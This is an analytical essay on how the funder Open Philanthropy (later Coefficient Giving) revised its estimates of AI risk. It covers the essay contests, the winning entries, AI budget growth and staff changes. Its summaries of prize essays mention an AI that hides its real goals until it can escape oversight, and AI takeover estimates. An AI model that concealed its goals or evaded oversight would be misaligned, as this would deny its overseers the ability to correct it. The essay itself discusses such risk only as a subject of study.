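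The rules also excluded some of the best reasons for moving money. Michael Dickens, replying to Beckstead and colleagues, noted that someone who showed that another cause mattered even more than AI could not win. He thought it would be very hard to cut the Fund's estimate of the danger from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to multiply its estimate of the cost of making AI safe by ten. Either change would make AI grants a tenth as cost-effective. In the earlier example, the first changes *p* and the second changes *K*, but the Fund had offered large prizes only for changing *p* or its estimate of when AGI would arrive. Niehaus's model suggests that wishful thinking is more likely to affect *K*. Beckstead answered that the Fund had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

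The blogger nostalgebraist thought experts would be more willing to enter if they knew of a critical review that had changed someone's mind at the Fund. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned reviews of reports the Fund relied on. Two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of one report thought explosive economic growth from AI very unlikely, and one of them put the chance at about zero. Karnofsky still came away more convinced that this could be the most important century. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report, pointed out that he had published a response to every review. He agreed that the two economists' probabilities were far below his own, and said he had explained why he still disagreed. That is a reasonable way to treat critics, but it gave potential entrants little idea of what kind of argument would persuade the Fund when a professional economist's had not.

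The Fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed that November. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, told entrants they were very unlikely to receive prizes and suggested they send their work to Open Philanthropy. The Fund had named in advance the figures that would count as a change of mind, which few funders do, but nobody knows whether its staff would have admitted reaching one.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

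Open Philanthropy had promised to run its own contest, partly to avoid wasting the work that people had already done for the Future Fund. The contest opened in March 2023, and Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. The total of $225,000 was less than half of what the Future Fund had offered for a single essay that reached one of its thresholds.

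The judges were staff from Open Philanthropy's global health and catastrophic risk teams. Open Philanthropy hid their names so that entrants would not write for any one person's beliefs, a precaution that also follows from Prendergast's theory of yes-men. It published the range of their estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe. By the earlier formula, a judge who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should want to give half the money to AI, and a judge who put it at 50% should want to give it 99%. The judges therefore disagreed with each other by more than most essays were likely to change any one judge's view.

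Open Philanthropy's judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about the timing or danger of advanced AI, and one third to whether it clarified the concepts. But they compared the essays with one another, so the six best would win even if none had changed anyone's estimate by more than a percentage point. The Future Fund would have paid its largest prizes only if its published estimates changed. Open Philanthropy set no such condition, so its payments are not evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

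It also dropped the outside jury. In the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), David Thorstad asked for a broader panel and said that foundations offering scientific prizes usually put at most one or two of their own people on the jury. Schukraft replied that he also worried about groupthink and that he and his colleagues had considered outside judges. They decided against them because they wanted essays that updated their own thinking, and an outside judge would find it harder to represent their point of view. Another commenter added that Open Philanthropy would learn nothing from an essay that won by appealing to an outside judge with arguments its own staff found unconvincing.

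Thorstad answered that an argument can be good without persuading Open Philanthropy. He and Schukraft were describing different tasks. Only the funder's staff can report whether their beliefs changed, but they are poorly placed to judge whether those beliefs should have changed. The Future Fund had planned for both tasks by adding a jury to its own judges, and Open Philanthropy could have done the same for little money.

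### The winning essays

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, shared first prize. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They argued that people save less if they expect to be either dead or very rich, and that lenders then demand higher interest. A standard formula for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

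where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of dying, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30%, which some forecasters expect from advanced AI, gives 31%. The actual rate on 30-year American government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%. Either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to spend on AI safety at once.

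The other first prize went to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). Some people fear that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did relative to other animals, and that safety methods won't keep up. Pope argued that humans made their leap when culture let each generation pass on much more of what it had learned, knowledge that had previously been lost when its members died. AI training has no comparable loss that a new system could gain from preventing, so in his view human evolution is no evidence of how suddenly AI will improve.

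David Wheaton, who won a second prize, estimated a less than 1% chance that ordinary training would produce a powerful AI that hides its real goals until it can escape oversight. Such a system would need long-term goals before it understood what its trainers wanted, and he thought the understanding would come first.

The other second prize went to Zach Freitas-Groff for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which estimated the risk from rough precedents such as the fate of other species after humans appeared, earlier threatening inventions and the rate of serious defects in consumer products. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. He also estimated that AI would control around 16% to 26% of the resources that humans control now. In the comments, he wrote that the exercise had lowered his estimate of extinction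 and raised his estimate of AI's importance. A judge whom he fully persuaded might have lowered her estimate of the risk and still asked for a larger AI budget.

Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably not an existential danger. Alex Bates won the other third prize for an essay that combined forecasters' survey answers about each stage on the way to catastrophe. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight than an ordinary average to high answers when most are low. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and his method gives about 9%. Several commenters objected to the result. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the averaging but said that Bates had wrongly treated the answers about different stages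 as independent.

Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 as spending on potential risks from advanced AI. Schukraft called the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which won the separate $75,000 prize, the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI. So none of the 135 entries seems to have impressed the staff as much as a large research project that wasn't done for the prize. The contest rules, which discouraged essays of more than 5,000 words, may partly explain this.

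### Openness without much change

When Schukraft announced the winners in September 2023, Chris Leong asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its views. Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view, and that he would not say the essays had collectively moved opinion "a ton" even among the judges. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the staff's beliefs.

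ShayBenMoshe then asked whether any essay had changed any judge's estimate, and added that it would be useful to know even if none had. Nobody from Open Philanthropy answered him in the discussion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. This was harder to tell because, according to the announcement, judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they disagreed with. Mowshowitz expected most of the effort on both sides to be wasted.

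Other commenters thought the judges had been too generous. Stein-Perlman thought some of the winning essays used hopeless methods and others were very weak evidence even if they were right. Daniel Eth said everybody already knew that markets were not pricing in AGI. A more damaging objection to the interest-rate essay is that investors who expect AGI soon have little reason to bet on it, since the bet would pay off only when they were dead or so rich that the winnings hardly mattered. Interest rates might then stay low whatever those investors believed. Ted Sanders, who had also entered an essay, defended the prize. He wrote that people with a lot of money at stake were acting as though AGI was far off, and that this is some evidence even if they turn out to be wrong.

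Pope's critics replied that animals already had other ways to pass on what they learned, such as imitation, so nobody understands humans' sudden advance well enough to rule out something similar in AI. If they are right, his essay weakens the case for sudden progress less than he thought.

Open Philanthropy's judges could have had good reasons not to be persuaded, even by strong essays. They may already have known the arguments. The interest-rate essay had been public since January 2023, two months before the panel published its estimates, so those estimates may already have allowed for it. Some of the winning essays disputed only one way AI could cause disaster, and a judge could accept all of Wheaton's argument and still worry about AI systems that cause harm without hiding their goals. If the commenters were right that the essays were weak, the judges were also right not to change their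 views much. But most of the commenters came from the same community as the judges, so their verdict is not very independent evidence.

On the less flattering reading, Open Philanthropy spent $300,000, a tiny sum beside its AI grants, on a reputation for openness and risked nothing. It set no threshold that an essay could cross and published none of the judges' estimates, from either before or after the contest. Schukraft's frankness counts somewhat against this reading, because a funder that mainly wanted credit would have been tempted to announce that it had learned a great deal. But all six winners argued in broadly the same direction, and the judging gave most weight to changing judges' beliefs, so the judges' estimates would naturally have fallen somewhat unless other entries had pushed them up. Perhaps they did fall, but by too little to count as "a ton". Nothing Open Philanthropy published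 can settle whether the essays deserved more influence than the judges gave them.

### What a contest would have to record

Each judge would have to write down an estimate before reading any entries. Publishing only the panel's range could hide large changes in individual estimates. If ten judges start between 5% and 50%, and the eight in the middle all drop from 20% to 10%, the range stays the same. The organisers could identify the judges by number to keep them anonymous, and seal the estimates until the end, since people tend to defend what they have said in public.

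The judges would also need to record what they expected the essays to argue, which Carlsmith had not done before he read the superforecasters' reviews. A few colleagues who don't read the entries should give estimates at the same times as the judges, to separate the effect of the essays from that of the news. OpenAI released GPT-4 within days of the contest's opening, which might have raised a judge's estimate while the essays lowered it.

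None of this would show bias by itself, but outsiders could test for it by rating the essays' quality without knowing how the judges had responded. If the judges changed their estimates less after reading essays that argued the danger is low than after equally good essays that argued it is high, that would be fairly direct evidence of confirmation pressure.

The funder would then have to say which estimates would lead it to change its budget, and by how much. The Future Fund in effect named such estimates, but it did not say how much its budget would change. It would also help to collect the judges' estimates again a year later, because people in Zimmermann's experiment accepted bad news at first, but its effect on their beliefs had largely faded within a month.

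Coefficient Giving does not appear to have repeated the contest. In 2026 Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, ran the *Manifund Essay Prize*, but it asked entrants how donors should spend, how to build an AI safety community in San Francisco and which forecasts would help people make decisions. It did not invite them to argue against a funder's estimate of the danger. According to one of the essays discussed in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders would be worth about $37.8 billion in total if the company went public at its valuation when the essay was written. If the accuracy argument is right, a contest like the one in 2023 should be worth more to funders now, because the same correction could redirect far more money.

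## How spending and research capacity followed changing estimates of AI risk

Open Philanthropy never disclosed whether its contest changed any judge's estimate of AI risk. Its leaders have written more openly about changing their own minds, and its budgets show how it spent money as their views changed.

### From critic to advocate

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides". But he did not think donors could do much good through the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He planned to learn more and was open to changing his mind "in either direction".

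In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, which people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate. The institute wanted to work out how to give an extremely capable AI goals that suit humanity. Karnofsky thought an AI designed this way would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

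Karnofsky thought it would be much safer to build AI as a tool than as an "agent". A tool like Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default, and he complained that the institute had ignored this possibility. He also considered the institute badly run, and concluded that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

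Karnofsky never thought AI was harmless, but he doubted that people would need to build the dangerous kind or that the people warning about it could help. He also assumed that real experts had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to make them.

By 2016 Karnofsky had given up that assumption. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises his reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives a fuller account. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or feared looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

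The biggest change came after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. The book won a good deal of praise, though Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he himself had made. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's safety conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

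He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and reward. This made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might struggle to see how either reached its conclusions.

This reversal is good evidence for the accuracy argument because the high estimate was unwelcome to Karnofsky. He had publicly criticized the leading advocates of AI safety and had no grants in the field to defend. He also identified a belief that events had contradicted, although he seems to have written down his prediction about the book only afterwards.

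Karnofsky's new opinion brought him closer to the people around him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and later ran the Future Fund. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part in his change of mind, though he thought it a relatively minor one. He also asked himself whether he had held his earlier views for bad reasons, such as not wanting to associate with low-status people. It didn't feel that way to him, but he knew of no good way to check.

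The lessons he drew make it harder for him to decide later that AI matters less. He resolved to treat a lack of expert support as weaker evidence against an argument, and to give more weight to ideas that attract attention among effective altruists. Both rules would have helped him recognise the importance of AI sooner. But they also make him less likely to be persuaded by a critic who points out that most economists are unworried, and they give more influence to effective altruists, who were already more worried than most people.

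### The case for making AI a priority

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was moderately confident in the 10% estimate and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes might make even a low probability important.

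Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected. His main reservation was that nobody could do anything useful about a technology so far away. He now thought it might be closer, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that they could start on some of the technical problems. In the earlier worked example, these changes raise *K*, which covers how much good the money can do, more than *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Niehaus's model suggests that donors' wishful thinking affects *K* most, but in 2016 Karnofsky had made few AI grants that he needed to believe were doing good.

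He also said that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, Open Philanthropy would still work on AI but would give it lower priority. He promised to review the use of senior staff time after about a year. He had therefore stated in advance a rough threshold for moving staff time away from AI.

Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber", so his team asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual network to talk and tried especially hard to find sceptics. By the time he wrote, the team had held 25 of these conversations and had become slightly more positive about the cause as a result. A small change was appropriate because most of the researchers had spent little time on the question. A few prominent people whom the team expected to be highly sceptical declined to speak, so the conversations probably understated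 the opposition.

### Six times the money in two years

Emily Oehlsen, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and biosecurity, gave the recent figures in its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by about September |

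In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

Oehlsen gave two main reasons for the increase. The first was that she and many experts expected transformative AI sooner than before. She cited rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software on their own, the revenue of the leading companies and her daily use of AI. The second was that Coefficient Giving expected other donors to bring much more money to the field. Hiring and planning take time, so it wanted organisations to start growing early in order to spend that money well.

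The second reason is that donors can have more money to give, even if their estimates of the danger haven't changed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) linked the next wave of safety funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Fast AI progress makes investors in such companies richer and persuades people that AI is urgent, so a growing budget could reflect new wealth, new beliefs or both.

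How a funder divides its money is better evidence of its estimates than the total. In the earlier example with square-root returns, a funder whose wealth doubles also doubles its giving to every cause, so the shares stay the same. The share for AI rises only if the funder raises its estimate of the danger or of what its money can do about it. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March letter that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. The share for this AI work therefore grew from roughly a quarter to roughly a third. In the example, a rise of about 25% in *p* × *K* would be enough to explain the larger share, even though AI spending more than doubled. Biosecurity spending grew slightly faster than AI spending that year, which also suggests that changed views about AI were not the only cause of the growth.

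Much of the increase came from the technical AI safety team, whose grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. Berger again attributes this mostly to *K*. By early 2025, better AI systems had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so the field could use more money and people. The team had also had a slow start in 2024, which makes the growth look larger. A shortage of grantmakers can keep spending below the level a funder's beliefs would justify, so spending can jump when the shortage eases even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

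### No comparable downward revision

Carlsmith's small move towards the superforecasters seems to be the nearest thing to a documented downward revision, and it came the year after he had more than doubled his estimate. No public document appears to record Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving deciding that AI risk was lower than it had thought and then cutting its AI budget. Outsiders might find such a change hard to detect because, as Schukraft told the contest's readers, the organisation has no official estimate.

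Open Philanthropy has left other causes. Criminal justice reform was one of its first programmes, and Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, reported that the programme had granted more than $130 million over six years. In November 2021 its staff moved to a new organisation, Just Impact. Inside Philanthropy (2021), in *With More Donors on Board*, reported that Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact $50 million to start and that five other donors promised $39 million.

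The move was part of a wider review of work on American policy. In its account of that year, Open Philanthropy also reported making its last grants in macroeconomic policy and changing its approach to housing and immigration. Good Ventures later withdrew from several smaller areas in 2024, for reasons that had more to do with the donors.

These exits show that Coefficient Giving can stop funding a cause it has publicly supported for years. But leaving AI would be much harder. In August 2026 alone, it committed about 2.7 times as much to AI as criminal justice reform had received in six years, and it has built more of its reputation on AI.

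Open Philanthropy described the spin-out of its criminal justice programme as "a valuable experiment" and a natural next step for a team that already advised other donors. On the closed programme's page, *Criminal Justice Reform*, it still called the cause important and underfunded. An exit from AI might look similar, with a generous final grant and praise for the field, so anyone waiting for an announcement that the danger had been exaggerated could miss it.

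Growth has also reduced the pressure to compare causes. According to Berger's March letter, Coefficient Giving applies its rule of equal returns only "sometimes" across causes. Because nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, Berger wanted staff to focus less on these trade-offs and more on ambitious projects. This is reasonable because some of the organisation's best grants went to groups that existed only because its staff had helped to found them. But staff who work on malaria have less reason to challenge the AI budget when their own is rising too.

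### Who checks the estimates

Moskovitz and Tuna rely on their staff for much of their view of AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had long cared most about global health and had not fully shared her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind because evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted "the colleagues who were closest to it", not because of any single argument. She had no personal attachment to AI to protect, which is some evidence that she updated honestly. But if donors defer to the AI staff, the accuracy of the donors' beliefs depends on how well somebody checks the staff's estimates.

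Two research teams that might have done some of this checking no longer existed by the end of 2025. In the middle of that year, the organisation's leaders closed the one that was supposed to prioritise among global catastrophic risks. Its former leader said in a public discussion that the team had never found a role that suited the organisation. Despite its name, it did little of what most people would call cause prioritisation. The programme teams knew their own fields better, so it mostly helped with their projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. Senior staff decided that it was not on course to answer their most important strategic questions, and that its members could do more good elsewhere.

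If that is right, the organisation had no effective team for this work even before the closure, so the closure removed less scrutiny than the team's name suggests. A programme team's expertise is a good reason to let it choose grants within its field, but a weaker reason to let it judge how much money the field should get, because it has a stake in the answer.

Coefficient Giving has kept a separate team of this kind for global health, and in 2026 it was expanding that team and hiring for its internal evaluation group. The former leader of the closed team thought this model worked better in global health, where researchers can explore unfamiliar literatures and build quantitative models. Catastrophic risks offer less data, which makes it harder for outsiders to improve on the specialists' judgement but also harder to notice the specialists' mistakes.

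The other team, Worldview Investigations, had produced Carlsmith's report on AI risk and commissioned reviews of it. It wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs, so nobody seems to have closed it to avoid unwelcome findings. Berger named Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson among the researchers who left that year. He was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that research organisations such as Forethought and METR could now do such work. He also felt a growing need for people who could turn outside research into grantmaking plans, and wrote that rebuilding an AI research team was "a potential priority" for 2026.

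Outside organisations can replace much of the lost research and may be freer to disagree. However, Coefficient Giving funds some of them, so those organisations have their own stake in the field's budget.

When a funder gives all its money to the better cause, the value of a study grows in proportion to the money at stake. A study that could have redirected the 2024 AI budget would therefore be worth about six times as much if it could redirect the 2026 budget. A funder that followed the accuracy argument should have wanted more of this research as its spending grew, but Coefficient Giving lost most of its dedicated researchers just before its largest increase. It could reply that staff time was its scarcest resource and that watching real AI systems had become more informative than theorising about them. That is plausible for estimating when powerful AI will arrive, but less so for estimating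 how likely people are to lose control of it.

### Faster grants and a larger budget for measurement

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its grant investigations and removed several steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Oehlsen gave the example of a $10 million grant for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who plans an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation about it.

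Less checking can be reasonable. By the earlier definition, investigating a grant is worthwhile only if it might change the decision, and Oehlsen wrote that staff had mainly cut steps for grants that were clearly good enough. Waiting for more evidence can also delay useful work. Tuna regrets that her foundation identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it waited for more research. A longer investigation would not have tested the estimate of AI risk either, since grantmakers ask whether a project will help and usually take the field's importance for granted. The faster process mainly makes it easier to overestimate what individual grants achieve.

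Coefficient Giving did spend more on one kind of evidence. It renewed its support for Epoch AI, which collects and publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave Epoch in the previous four. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, improve its tests of AI systems and study AI's effects on the economy. The grant funds evidence that might be unwelcome, because Epoch's data would be among the first to show a slowdown in AI progress, and Coefficient Giving could not easily keep that private.

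But Epoch's data are mostly about how fast AI is advancing. Someone could accept all of the data and still disagree with Coefficient Giving about whether advanced AI will escape human control, which was the main disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Oehlsen also wrote that most of her division's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off. If so, evidence of a slowdown would affect only part of the budget.

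Since its Forecasting Fund closed on March 30, 2026, Coefficient Giving has made its main forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. The AI fund may be better at choosing useful forecasts, but it now helps decide whether to pay for forecasts that could weaken the case for its own budget.

### Rebuilding the research staff

By mid-2026, Coefficient Giving was trying to hire researchers again. In a job advertisement, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, it admitted that it lacked "the time or the specialized depth" to answer many of the questions that should guide its decisions. It expected to make one senior hire for the central team of its global catastrophic risks (GCR) division, perhaps followed by a small group, and wanted more researchers for a team that plans for the early arrival of transformative AI.

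The senior researcher would advise on when AI might arrive, which dangers matter most, how to divide staff between projects and how good an opportunity must be before the division funds it. This advice could reduce spending, because a higher bar would mean fewer grants now. According to the advertisement, the researcher should also enjoy "picking apart claims". But none of the sample questions is about whether some of the AI money would do more good in global health or farm animal welfare.

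Other research positions are based on the assumption that there will be far more money to spend. One researcher would look for projects related to advanced AI that could use tens of billions of dollars. That researcher might well conclude that no good projects exist on that scale, but the job would not include arguing that AI deserves less money.

Coefficient Giving also told applicants that the roles might not suit people who would rather publish interesting conclusions than inform decision-makers privately. Carlsmith's team, by contrast, had written for sceptical outsiders. Private research may influence grants more quickly, and its authors can be blunt because critics will not quote them. But outsiders will not know whether anyone wrote an unwelcome estimate or what happened to it.

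### Honest updating or confirmation pressure

A funder that wants the truth should take AI risk more seriously when AI advances faster than it expected, and a funder that wants to confirm its cause will do so too. Suppose that in a year of rapid progress an honest funder has a 90% chance of raising its AI budget and a biased one has a 99% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would put the chance of bias at only 52% after seeing an increase.

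We would learn much more from a disappointing year about whether a funder is honest or biased. Suppose that after such a year, an honest funder would lower its estimate 60% of the time and a biased one 10%. If the funder lowered its estimate, the chance that it was honest would rise from 50% to 86%. If it did not, the chance that it was biased would rise from 50% to 69%. These figures are illustrative, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values.

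The organisation's leaders have repeatedly changed their minds in the same direction, with Karnofsky, Berger, Tuna and Oehlsen all coming to treat AI as more urgent. This doesn't necessarily mean they were biased towards alarm. If they had started with inflated estimates, events should have led them to lower those estimates more often. Berger says he kept half expecting progress to slow and kept being wrong, so he seems to have reacted too little. Even someone who reacts correctly can raise their estimate several times in a row. Suppose that each year brings a 75% chance of a small rise and a 25% chance of a fall three times as large. The estimate is then unbiased, but it will still rise three years in a row 42% of the time.

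Berger raised another possibility in a footnote to his letter, where he noted that expecting recent trends to continue can drive financial bubbles. A funder that simply extrapolates would raise its estimate in fast years and lower it in slow ones. Lowering its estimate after a slow year would therefore not show that it had weighed the evidence well.

Berger thought there was "maybe a lull" in AI progress in mid-2025, and joked that forecasts seem to lengthen in summer and shorten in winter. A lull would have been a small test of whether the staff react to disappointing news as readily as to exciting news, but they published no estimates from before and after it, and annual spending figures are too coarse to show a pause of a few months.

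Evidence about safety could provide a better test, because it does not require AI progress to slow. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that if researchers found highly promising ways to prevent accidents, it could make sense to focus more on deliberate misuse. An honest funder should therefore sometimes worry less about losing control of AI even as it expects powerful AI sooner, and should move money accordingly. A funder under pressure to confirm its cause would tend to treat both faster progress and good safety results as reasons to spend more, taking the safety results as proof that its grants work. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if Coefficient Giving said in advance which safety results would lead it to spend less on preventing loss of control.

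## Reputation, identity and dependence on one donor

In June 2024 Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy's AI grants, spent hours in an online discussion with people who were upset that he and Cari Tuna had decided to stop some of their funding, explaining why they had done so. Large donors seldom explain such decisions in public, and his answers are the best first-hand evidence of what motivates him besides expected impact.

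### Leaving good work unfunded

Good Ventures had announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. The exits came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly and found that its leaders had too little time for so many strategies, so it wanted to concentrate on fewer that they believed in. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures was "very likely" giving up significant opportunities to do good.

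The announcement did not name the sub-causes. Readers who knew the affected groups listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, known as digital minds. Berger confirmed that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures would not pay for it. He apologised to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

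A funder that allocates by expected impact can have good reason to turn down a good grant. If its leaders' time is scarce, a grant that does 8 units of good and takes them one hour may be a better choice than one that does 10 units and takes ten hours. Several readers doubted that time was the real constraint, and one asked why digital minds should take more of it than technical AI safety.

### Energy, conviction and reputation

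One of the doubters was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. He guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna either did not think the work was valuable or disliked its effect on their reputation. Moskovitz first answered that the point about reputation was basically right, though he thought the damage affected the whole effective altruism movement and not just the couple. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back part of this answer because he felt that readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to.

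He also wrote that funding something contentious uses up a donor's energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which he considered "more finite than capital". Nearly every cause took some of his energy, and he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction. He had long considered whether insects deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him that they did. The cuts, he wrote, were to causes in which he had little conviction and which had the "highest pain potential".

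Unlike reputation alone, this account explains why Good Ventures kept funding AI safety even though, as one commenter pointed out, most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned AI risk, FTX and billionaire philanthropy. Suppose a grant would do 10 units of good if the idea behind it is sound, and the donor considers the burden of defending it as bad as losing 4 units. A donor who is 90% sure of the idea expects 9 units and accepts the burden, while one who is 30% sure expects 3 units and does not.

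If Moskovitz weighs AI risk in the same way, bad press will hardly affect his support while he remains convinced of the danger. But if a low estimate weakened his conviction, bad press would give him a reputational reason to withdraw that support as well.

Habryka thought that Good Ventures had not only cut its number of priorities but also blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, since Lightcone worked on AI safety and still could not get a grant. Moskovitz accepted some of this. He had started with a "scalpel", but could not predict which grants would cause trouble later, so he made broader cuts. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. That sounds more like a moral objection than a concern for his reputation, and another reader of the exchange also thought the moral disagreement mattered more.

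Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community around LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). He was willing to accept less expected impact to avoid that responsibility. The argument that a funder's need for accurate estimates offsets the pressure to confirm his cause assumes he would not make that trade.

The admission is credible because it is awkward for a donor known for maximising impact, and because Moskovitz knew his own reasons better than anyone else in the discussion. But he had an obvious motive to talk about energy and responsibility instead of image. Habryka had lost funding and told Moskovitz that he considered the couple's whole portfolio harmful to the world. He knew about the policy only from one email and what others had told him, and he called his understanding of it very limited. Still, the two men agreed,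 from opposite sides, that Good Ventures had stopped supporting some work on AI for reasons other than its expected impact, so this part of the story is fairly secure.

No unwelcome estimate of AI risk prompted the exits, and they may make future estimates less likely to confirm the cause. Many regular LessWrong users worry about AI at least as much as Open Philanthropy's staff do. A funder that distances itself from some of the most alarmed people will hear less from them, so its own estimate might fall.

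Reputation could also soften what staff say in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for decades, suspects that effective altruists make milder statements because those are what people can say in polite company. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He wrote that, on his own reading of the arguments, he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under conditions close to today's would probably kill or disempower everyone. He is less sure once he gives weight to other people's views, and he says he and Yudkowsky differ over how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technology. Muehlhauser stated the alarming view under his own name, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's suspicion, at least in his case.

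In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed itself. Open Philanthropy reported that the couple were now open to supporting digital minds research and would consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller fields. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change and played it down, because it was by then working with more donors. New evidence, more free time or fading memories of past controversies could each explain the change. Still, the couple reopened a field sixteen months after publicly closing it, so they do not seem very afraid of changing course.

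### Whether staff shade their estimates

Habryka and Muehlhauser had argued about the donors' influence soon after the American elections of November 2024. Muehlhauser had written a post to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his division's AI grants, including the belief that it would not support right-of-centre work. A reader noticed that the post did not mention Good Ventures. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy.

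He did not think this should change what anyone did. His team had searched for such projects for years and could offer them millions of dollars from other donors, perhaps tens of millions, but had found only a few that were good enough. Habryka suspected that the team seldom met the people who could do this work, partly because of choices that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. If he was right, the donors' preferences partly caused the shortage, because people who expect a refusal do not found organisations or apply.

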